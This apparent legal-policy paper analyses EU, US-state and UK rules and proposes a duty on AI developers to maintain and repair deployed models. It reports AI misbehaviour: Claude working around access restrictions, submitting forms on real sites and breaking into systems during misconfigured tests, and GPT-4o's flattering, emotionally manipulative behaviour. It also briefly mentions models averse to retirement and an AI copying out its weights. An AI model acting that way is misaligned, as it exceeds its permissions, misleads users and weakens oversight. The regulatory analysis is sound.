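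Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that even the reporting duty is incomplete. He says an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act, but future incidents may not be.

The chapter is firmer about risks that a developer judges unacceptable. The developer must then restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again before carrying on. This is a duty to put something right, but each developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it has to justify to the AI Office. Developers therefore have an incentive to set lenient criteria, as owners of listed buildings would if they could define disrepair themselves.

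### Methods and missing standards

Article 55 does contain a rule about how developers must do the work. Evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026. Once such standards exist, a developer that follows them will be legally presumed to comply, but signing the Code does not bring that presumption.

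Standards for high-risk systems have been slow to arrive. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Most of the prescribed methods were not ready in time, whereas the usual worry is that such methods will become outdated.

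The Code's safety chapter refers repeatedly to the "state of the art", a standard that rises as practice improves, but for security it lists specific protections. A developer can depart from most of these if its alternative achieves the same objective and it explains why in the Model Report. Unlike with an approved alternative, which a regulator must first accept as at least as good as the prescribed method, the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. This is quick, but it depends on the AI Office having enough staff to notice a poor substitute. The Code's drafting chairs wanted the Office's safety unit to have 100 staff.

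### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems include a clear duty to fix faults. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and those built into certain regulated products. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after release.

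Under the 2026 amendments, developers do not have to comply with these rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, an ordinary chatbot that answers questions about medicines is unlikely to be high-risk, though one sold for diagnosis or treatment may come under medical device law.

The duty also falls on the provider of the system, who may have built it on another company's model. A firm that sells a triage tool to hospitals could add a filter or switch the tool off, but it couldn't fine-tune weights that only the model's developer holds. It would depend on its contract with the developer to get a fault in the model repaired. Anyone drafting a maintenance duty should decide whether to place it on the system's provider, the model's developer, or both.

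The transitional rules may also discourage safety improvements. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. This is meant to spare existing products, but a provider considering a major safety improvement might reasonably ask whether a smaller patch would preserve the exemption.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", who have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million. Making a model available for others to use counts as deploying it, so hosted models are covered.

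A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with its reasons for the change, within 30 days. Every frontier developer must publish a short report on a model before or when it releases a "substantially modified" version, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. A large developer sets out in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

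National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) sets out the duties in force in July 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries of incidents by 1 January 2027.

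Only extreme incidents count under this law. Catastrophic risk means a model materially contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The medicines chatbot does none of these things. Even if its advice killed 60 people in 60 separate conversations, the developer would probably have nothing to report.

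For the risks it covers, the law makes a large developer's voluntary promises enforceable. If the developer's framework commits it to fix a certain kind of fault within a week, missing that deadline breaks the law, so volunteering a precise deadline is risky. But the developer can replace the promise with a weaker one, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT. The two laws have the same thresholds, annual review of frameworks and definition of a critical safety incident. The RAISE Act covers hosted models available in New York.

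New York requires faster reports. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

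The state's Department of Financial Services also has a broad power, which California's agency lacks, to make rules implementing the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The department may consider requiring further information, including about what follows a critical safety incident. It could plausibly use this power to make developers report whether they had repaired the fault behind an incident. Ordering them to repair it would be harder to justify, because the examples in the rulemaking section all concern reporting, publishing or sharing information.

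Both laws may face a federal challenge. DWT points to a presidential order directing federal agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Illinois has also passed a law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three state laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

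That is a good argument against writing today's patching techniques into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring repair at all. A legislature could use an outcome rule, which would require the developer to stop the chatbot giving the dangerous answer but leave the method open.

### Paying for missing updates under EU product law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) requires manufacturers to compensate people for injury and certain other damage caused by defective products. Victims do not have to prove negligence. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

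The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet, so it covers commercial hosted chatbots. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, and therefore some published models.

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a product was probably not defective when they released it. Article 11 removes that defence if the defect comes from the lack of a software update that was necessary for safety and within the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts its own model can hardly deny having that control. It also cannot rely on the state of scientific knowledge at launch, because the test covers the whole period in which it controls the model. The standard for a hosted model can therefore rise after release, whereas in *Robbins* the condition of a building at listing fixes what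 a council can demand.

All this gives a developer a strong reason to patch, but according to its introductory text, the directive does not oblige developers to supply updates. A developer could leave a fault in place after deciding that compensation would cost less than repair. A victim would also have to prove that the model's answer caused the injury, although the directive lets courts order disclosure of evidence and, in some difficult cases, presume a defect or a causal link.

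A more basic doubt is whether bad advice would make the medicines chatbot a defective product at all. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The court held, under the previous directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information from its definition of a product.

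A chatbot developer will cite that case. A claimant can reply that the newspaper only printed someone's advice, whereas the chatbot's software produced the dangerous answer and was itself defective. The claimant has the better argument, because the directive names AI systems as products and many of them are made to give answers. But until a court decides, a developer can't be sure whether a wrong answer exposes it to liability.

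### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, requires repairs, but only of security weaknesses. It covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities "without delay" and generally provide security updates free of charge. They must do so for a support period of at least five years, unless people will probably use the product for less time.

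Since 11 September 2026, the regulation has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must give a first warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duties to repair and to set a support period begin on 11 December 2027.

The regulation generally does not cover a hosted model that people reach only through a website. If the developer also sells or supplies a phone app that cannot work without the model, the regulation probably covers the developer's remote processing as part of the app. The same model could then be covered when someone uses it through the app but not when they use it through a browser. A drafter who wants to cover hosted models should name them rather than rely on the word "product".

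The regulation also covers only a narrow kind of fault, a vulnerability, which is a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. An AI assistant would have one if a hidden instruction in an email could make it send a user's files to a stranger. The wrong answer about medicines would not count, because it doesn't involve an attack.

Some of the rules prescribe methods. Manufacturers must have a policy for receiving reports of vulnerabilities, test their products regularly and, where technically feasible, supply security updates separately from new features. Customers can then accept a security fix without also accepting a redesigned product. This separation will often be harder for AI models, because fine-tuning a model to resist one attack can change how it behaves in other situations. The words "where technically feasible" make some allowance for this difficulty, and a drafter adapting the rule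 for model weights should keep them.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has less binding law. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a private member's bill in March 2025 that would have created an AI authority, but such bills rarely become law without government support. Legislation may have been introduced since, so anyone drafting for the UK would need to check the current parliamentary session. The government has an AI Security Institute that tests frontier models, but the chairs of the EU's safety chapter said in 2025 that it "does not even have regulation to enforce".

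Since 29 April 2024, the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations have required manufacturers of consumer connected devices, such as smart speakers and doorbells, to publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. Buyers can compare these periods, but the law sets no minimum length. The rules do not apply to a hosted model on its own, even if a smart speaker they cover depends on it.

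The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs defective products in Great Britain, where the EU's new liability directive does not apply. Under the Act, courts judge a product's safety largely by what people could expect when the producer supplied it. This test suits products that stay the same after sale better than a chatbot that changes every few weeks. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, took on a review of this law in 2025.

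The most relevant British document, the government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, is voluntary. Published in January 2025, it has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal, and it applies both to hosted models and to software that customers run themselves. Developers should provide security updates and patches where possible and tell the organisations running the system about them. If no update is possible, developers should have other plans to reduce the risk. Organisations running the system should log what it does and look for unexpected changes in its behaviour.

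The code also expects developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and to test its security again. This is a sensible precaution, because an update can introduce faults or bring back old ones, but developers decide which updates are major. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. A contract between a customer and a developer can make the standard binding on them, but neither has to sign one. Like the code, the standard deals with security, so it would not require anyone to correct the medicines answer.

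### Which laws require a repair

The clearest repair duties are in the EU. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to correct or withdraw systems that break the rules, and manufacturers will have to fix security vulnerabilities. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice already have to act when they judge a systemic risk unacceptable. California and New York require large developers to publish plans and follow them. Both states also require reports of extreme incidents. The Product Liability Directive can make manufacturers liable for harm caused by some failures to update, while the UK's connected products law requires only a statement of how long security updates will last.

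None of these laws clearly requires the chatbot's developer to correct the answer about medicines. A maintenance duty would fill a gap if it covered serious everyday faults in hosted models and set a deadline for repairing them as well as reporting them. It would also have to define faults by something other than the developer's own criteria and keep applying to older models that people still use. It would add less on cybersecurity, where a second set of deadlines might get in the way.

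| Law or code, and start date | Hosted model covered? | Who must monitor | Who must fix | By when | Prescribed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, models with systemic risk: 2 August 2025 | Yes | Developer | Developer, for systemic risks; signatories apply their own criteria | No repair deadline; signatories report incidents in 2 to 15 days | Standardised evaluation, but no standards yet; the Code mostly gives examples |
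| EU AI Act, high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, as part of a high-risk system | Provider of the system | Provider of the system | Immediately | Optional standards, mostly unfinished |
| California SB 53: 1 January 2026 | Yes | No express duty; large developers follow their own framework | Nobody, unless the framework promises it | Incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | None |
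| New York RAISE Act: 1 January 2027 | Yes | As in California | As in California | Incident reports in 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | None |
| EU Product Liability Directive: products reaching the market after 9 December 2026 | Yes, if commercial | No express duty | Nobody, but the manufacturer may owe compensation | No repair deadline | None |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting 11 September 2026, repairs 11 December 2027 | Usually only as part of an app or device | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, for security vulnerabilities | Without delay, during the support period | Some, including separate security updates where feasible |
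| UK connected products law: 29 April 2024 | No | No express duty | Nobody; the manufacturer states how long security updates will last | No repair deadline | None for repairs |
| UK AI cyber security code and ETSI standard: voluntary, from 2025 | Yes | Organisation running the system | Developer, for security faults where possible | No deadline | New security tests after major updates |

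## Deciding which AI systems are covered and for how long

Listing protects a building from an owner who might prefer to demolish it or strip out the panelling. The public benefits, including people who may never go inside. A maintenance duty on AI developers would mainly protect the public from harm caused by the model. Because the purposes differ, a drafter can borrow only part of the listing system when deciding which AI systems to cover and for how long.

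The principle that the state may control a private asset for public reasons applies to AI models as well as buildings. A developer owns its weights just as the Suffolk family owns its farmhouse, but ownership does not settle whether the public has a stake in how the owner looks after them. A drafter could take the same principle from food or car safety law.

Listed building law presumes that a building should be kept, so an owner needs consent to demolish it. That presumption should not carry over to AI models, because switching off a chatbot whose dangerous advice nobody can correct is a good outcome for the public. A drafter should therefore choose which systems to cover by the harm an unrepaired fault could do, and should not oblige a developer to keep a model merely because it is popular or historically important.

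### Choosing which systems to cover

A regulator could pick models one at a time, as the Secretary of State picks buildings. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can already designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The official making the decision can consider what the model does and who relies on it. But the developer has no duty until the official acts, and by then it may have replaced the model. Anthropic's list of retirement dates, *Model deprecations*, shows that a version of its Claude Opus 4.1 model dated 5 August 2025 went out of service exactly a year later, so if designation had taken nine months, the duty would have applied for only three months.

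A threshold based on training computation avoids that delay. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group advising the state, notes that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and that whoever runs the computers may be able to check it. However, Pistillo and Villalobos, cited in *Beyond Training* (2026), describe four ways developers can build a frontier-level model without crossing the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, and using more computing power when the model answers.

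A threshold based on training computation can miss capable models. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have escaped a Californian bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training computation is also a poor guide to how many people a fault can reach, because a model that was expensive to train may have few users, while a small one may answer patients' questions for a health service. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends using such thresholds, if at all, as an inexpensive first filter.

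Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies instead of models. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A spending threshold would spare start-ups, and they expect legislators to revise it less often than a technical one. A company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be obvious in such a small industry.

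*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is more cautious about company-level tests, because small developers can build very influential models. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Such tests raise another problem for a maintenance duty. A company that stopped developing models but kept selling its old ones might fall below a spending threshold just when those models most needed attention. A revenue threshold would reduce this risk, though a company could try to move its sales to an affiliate.

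A test based on the number of users best fits the purpose of the duty. The EU's Digital Services Act already applies extra rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. User numbers are available only after launch, but that matters less for a duty that also begins after launch. A developer could lower its count by splitting users across several versions, or by leaving out those who reach the model through another company's app. The law would have to count users by every route and make developers report the totals. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns, citing experience in New York, that a rule may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it applies to them.

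Measured capability suits a law about misuse, because tests can show, for example, whether a model helps with cyberattacks. But experts disagree about which tests to trust, and a developer could choose easy ones. It could also lower a model's score by limiting computation during the test, since models like o1 do better with more. Capability is also the wrong measure for the medicines fault, because weaker models have it too.

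For everyday faults, the main test should be the number of users. Spending or computation could determine which developers must register and report their user numbers, and individual designation could cover a system that serves a small but vulnerable group, such as a hospital's triage tool. Once the duty applies to a system, it should last until the system is withdrawn, unless the regulator agrees to end it sooner. Otherwise the duty could lapse as people stopped using the system, leaving the remaining users unprotected.

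### Several versions and adapted models

A single model name can cover several sets of weights, much as one listing covers all the houses of Bath's Royal Crescent. For example, OpenAI's list of retirements, *Deprecations*, gives different end dates for the original version of GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, and for a later version that followed the updates in ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI updated the model in April 2025 in a way that made it excessively flattering, then withdrew the update. A business whose software used the original version would presumably not have been affected by the update or its withdrawal.

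The European Commission's guidelines treat anything the original provider later develops from the same large training run as the same model, not a new one, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). A maintenance duty should copy this rule, or a developer could escape its obligations by renaming an update. But the duty must apply to every version still in service, because patching one set of weights doesn't fix the others. The developer holds all the weights, so it can fairly bear this duty.

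Amazon and Google own and run some of the platforms that offer Claude models and set their own retirement dates, so a model may remain in use there after Anthropic has retired it. In those cases, the developer should have to supply the patch and the cloud company should have to install it.

Responsibility is harder to divide when another company adapts the model. Suppose a pharmacy chain fine-tunes a hosted chatbot on its product leaflets. Under European Commission guidelines, the chain becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, which hardly any pharmacy would do. Even then, its obligations cover only its own modification. This threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but a short training run can still do serious damage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people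 have fine-tuned thousands of published text models specifically to disable their safeguards, presumably with computation far below the threshold.

It would be fairer to assign the duty to whoever can make the repair. The regulator could ask the original model and the pharmacy's version the same questions about medicines. If only the pharmacy's version gives dangerous answers, the likely cause is its training data, instructions or filters, and the pharmacy should fix them. If both give dangerous answers, the original developer should make the permanent repair, because only it can change the underlying weights. The pharmacy can still add a filter or take the chatbot offline in the meantime, and should have to do so, much as a council props up a wall before anyone rebuilds it.

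### Models used only inside the developer

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes companies using their own powerful models to write code and automate research. These internal versions often have fewer safeguards than the public ones and more access to the company's systems. Only the developer can repair them, so only the developer could bear the duty to maintain them. It is less obvious that a law to protect the public should cover internal versions.

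Existing and proposed rules differ on how they treat models used only inside the developer's company. The European Commission treats a model as on the market if its developer uses it in a process essential to providing a product or service to others, or in one that affects people's rights. California and New York require large developers to assess the risks of using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A federal bill introduced in 2025 defined deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper say this definition would leave purely internal systems with no enforcement mechanism.

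Given its purpose, the duty should cover a model that edits the code of a chatbot with millions of users. A fault in the model can reach those users indirectly, and they will not know there is anything to complain about. But the public has little at stake if employees use an experimental model to summarise their own meetings.

Regulators would need more information than they now get to enforce a maintenance duty. New York's register will identify the large developers but not the systems they run internally, so the duty would also need a register of systems. Registration would have to start when staff begin relying on a model for real work, because an internal model may never have a release date.

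### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download and cannot roll back copies that turn out to be faulty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, hosting sites can deter casual users by taking the model down, and the developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has more than three million downloads a month from one hosting site, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers also cannot monitor how people use the copies or trace misuse to its source.

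The usual licences reinforce this loss of control. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that open-source licences grant an irrevocable right to modify and redistribute the work, and typically disclaim warranties and limit the licensor's liability. A statute imposing a maintenance duty should state expressly that these terms do not remove the duty.

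In one respect, though, an open-weight model is more like the farmhouse roof than a hosted model is, because anyone with a copy and enough skill can work on it. A company that offers the model to the public as a service can install a correction or write its own, so the law could fairly require it to repair the copy it runs. It would be unfair to make the original developer repair copies it cannot reach, but the law could require it to publish a corrected version, warn the users it knows about and stop distributing the faulty version.

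Private individuals running copies at home may ignore the correction, and some will have removed the safeguards on purpose. No regulator could realistically enforce a maintenance duty against them. Legislators who find that risk unacceptable for a particular model would have to restrict the publication of its weights, because a maintenance duty would apply only after people already had them.

### How developers retire models

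Developers retire hosted models frequently, partly because of cost. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. OpenAI promises customers who build software on its models at least six months' notice before it retires most models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. It may act faster if safety or legal compliance requires it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice and a guarantee at launch that the model would be available for at least a year.

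Both companies call a model "legacy" when it is still available but no longer receives updates. A maintenance duty should require developers to keep fixing safety faults in legacy models while people can still use them. The duty would probably change developers' behaviour more for these models than for any others.

Many users of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had little time to adjust. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after paying subscribers complained. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users, or 100,000 in every 100 million, still chose it each day. Petitioners for the release of the model's weights disputed the figure, arguing that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users could not select GPT-4o, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese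 technology outlet 量子位. A separate petition to keep the model available had 23,930 signatures by October.

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the campaign's hashtag, Keep4o, and used a language model to classify them. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, 42% for continued access, and 12% for a fairer transition, for example with more notice. Only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), another study of the campaign, found that some people had built GPT-4o into their work and others had become attached to it as a companion. Both studies looked at campaigners, so they are poor evidence of what most users wanted, but they do show that abrupt retirement harms some users.

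GPT-4o also shows why popularity is a bad reason to protect a model. About 21% of the posts with demands in Wu's study opposed changes to the model's behaviour, such as new safety mechanisms. In September 2025, OpenAI had confirmed that it could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. A maintenance duty might require that kind of change. Two months later, seven lawsuits accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations, according to 量子位. A legal presumption against changing GPT-4o could have made it harder to fix the faults alleged in those lawsuits.

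### Keeping the weights without running the service

In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. Anthropic had already promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

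Model weights in storage need protection from theft, but they don't need filters, monitoring or patches because nobody is using the model. Investigators can still test them if a harm comes to light years later. Keeping the model in service requires computers and staff, and the model can go on hurting people. A preservation rule modelled on Anthropic's promise would therefore cost little, and would meet some of the objections to retirement without leaving a faulty model in use.

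Even storage carries some risk. *On model weight preservation* argues that keeping the weights of a severely dangerous model after an emergency shutdown could be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI might copy them out. The regulator should be able to order deletion then. Fiora Starlight (2026) objects to retirement itself in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for the research group Anima Labs, arguing that it disrespects models that are averse to it and makes later models harder to align with human aims. Anthropic interviews models before retiring them partly for such reasons, though it calls model welfare the most speculative of its concerns. Legislators can leave open whether retirement is wrong, since storage at least keeps later access possible.

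### When the duty should end

A company's announcement that it has retired a model is a poor test of when the duty should end, because users could still encounter faults in the model afterwards. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying subscribers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February but still let other companies build on it, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

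With a fixed support period, like the EU's five years for security updates, customers know how long they can count on repairs. But it is hard to choose one length for hosted models. Claude Opus 4.1 was in service for only a year, so five years would be far too long for it. GPT-4o, however, was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so a one-year period would have expired while it was still the default.

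Ending the duty when the service ends avoids both problems. Somebody has to maintain a model while anyone can use it through the developer or a platform the developer supplies. Once nobody can use it this way, there is nothing left to patch. But a developer may retire a model early to escape the cost of maintaining it, leaving a hospital or business a few weeks to replace it.

The law should therefore add a duty to withdraw safely. Developers would have to give notice, keep patching until the last day, help customers test a replacement, and store the weights and records afterwards. Six months' notice is realistic for a widely used model, since OpenAI already gives it to many business customers. The regulator should be able to shorten or waive it when a model is too dangerous to leave running. Proper notice may also make people less likely to rebuild a retired model outside its developer's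 control. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people doing this with GPT-4o before its retirement.

A fixed period makes sense for developers of open-weight models, because they may have no service whose closure could end the duty. The law could require them to supply corrections and warnings for, say, five years after they last distributed the weights. A company that runs a copy for the public would remain responsible for that copy until switching it off.

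## Defining disrepair in a model and carrying out the repair

A listed building decays even if nobody touches it. Frost splits tiles, damp rots joists, and a surveyor can measure the damage and compare it with any surviving record of the building's condition at listing. A saved copy of a model's weights, by contrast, will be identical in ten years. A developer that has left its model alone can therefore truthfully tell an inspector that it is in its original condition, even though it may endanger the people using it. A maintenance duty has to define disrepair to cover such a model and allow for how unpredictable repairs can be.

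### How a model becomes unsafe while its weights stay the same

A model can become outdated when the facts change. If a medicines regulator issues a new warning in June, a chatbot whose training data ended in January may still give an answer that was correct in spring but is now dangerous. Misuse also changes, so a filter written to catch last year's frauds may miss this year's because fraudsters now ask for different things.

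Users can also come to rely on a model more heavily than its developer expected. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes people turning to ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a main focus. An over-agreeable answer can do far more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking a prescribed drug than to someone choosing a title for a poem.

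New tools and connections matter more with each generation of models, because a model with a web browser can act on bad advice instead of just writing it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. A model with the same weights but no internet connection could not have taken any of these actions.

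Other faults exist from the start but are found late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test and connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August 2026, it discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts, including one that recorded a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

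Evidence of the January incident was therefore in the company's own files for about seven months. If a deadline for repair runs only from the day a developer learns of a fault, a developer can avoid it by never checking for faults. The deadline should run from the day the developer knew of the fault or would have known through reasonable monitoring.

In most of these examples, an inspector who examined only the weights would find no change, so disrepair has to be a condition of the whole deployed system as people currently use it.

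### What to measure the system against

The most obvious baseline is the system's condition at release, which resembles the baseline in *Robbins*. The developer puts the same questions to the current version and the saved release copy, and compares the answers. This works well for finding regressions, which are faults that a change has introduced or brought back. But a chatbot that has always given the dangerous answer about medicines would be in perfect repair by this test. So would one whose facts have gone out of date, because the saved copy would give the same outdated answer.

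A fixed minimum deals with both. The law or a regulator could say, for example, that a chatbot may give no more than one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions about combining medicines. The developer would then have to meet that figure whatever the model was like on release day. But somebody must choose the harms, the figures and the questions, and a single overall score is not enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same overall rate of bad answers can fail in entirely different ways. Its benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each retrained model with its original. Without that separation, a chatbot that is rude in 2% of its answers would score the same as one that recommends overdoses in 2%. Each serious harm would need its own minimum, revised as models improved.

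A standard of current good practice would update without anyone having to amend it. If several developers found a cheap way to halve dangerous answers about medicines, the rest would have to follow. But the companies under the duty would largely define good practice between them, and a developer could fall into breach without changing its own model, because a competitor had improved. That may be right for a chatbot that hospitals use. Experts would still argue at length over what good practice was at the time, and some old models may be unable to reach it at a reasonable cost.

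The fixed minimum is the best of the three for defining disrepair, because a developer can know in advance whether it complies. Good practice should guide the regulator when it revises the figures, and patches should be checked against the saved copy. A draft might read: "A deployed system is in disrepair if, as people currently use it, it falls below the published minimum for a serious harm, or if a change has made it materially worse in that respect than the version it replaced or the version first released." The reason for naming both earlier versions is arithmetical, and is discussed below with the number of tests.

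### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. It combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour an agreeable answer over a better one. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which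 had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour before deployment generally looked good. So did a trial with a small number of users, though users in such a trial would be expected to favour flattery. None of the tests tracked sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published principles for model behaviour discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to release it.

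The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use for two days and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which they did over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting less than a week could reach a very large number of them.

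The repair was quick and, as far as anyone has reported, successful, but detection had failed even though OpenAI ran four kinds of pre-release check. A law requiring developers to run those four checks would not have stopped the update. A rule requiring the company to write down its testers' objections and answer them might have. OpenAI has since promised something similar, saying it will treat personality and other behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it cannot measure them precisely. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, so a business whose staff used ChatGPT would have had no particular reason to check its answers that weekend.

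### Kinds of patch, from a new instruction to a new model

OpenAI used two kinds of patch in two days. The table below lists the main kinds from shallowest to deepest. Most of its speed and cost entries are rough estimates, because developers rarely publish how long a patch took or what it cost.

| Patch | Speed | Cost | Reach | Typical regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Hours | Very low | Products whose instructions the developer writes | Odd refusals or changes of tone; little effect in situations the wording did not foresee |
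| Filter | Days | Low to build, but it runs on every request | Every service connected to the filter | Blocks harmless requests |
| Restricted tools | Hours or days | Low for the developer, higher for customers who used the tool | What the system can do, not what it says | Legitimate tasks fail; the model may try another route |
| Rollback | About a day | Low, if the developer kept the earlier version | Everyone on the faulty version | Old faults return and recent improvements disappear |
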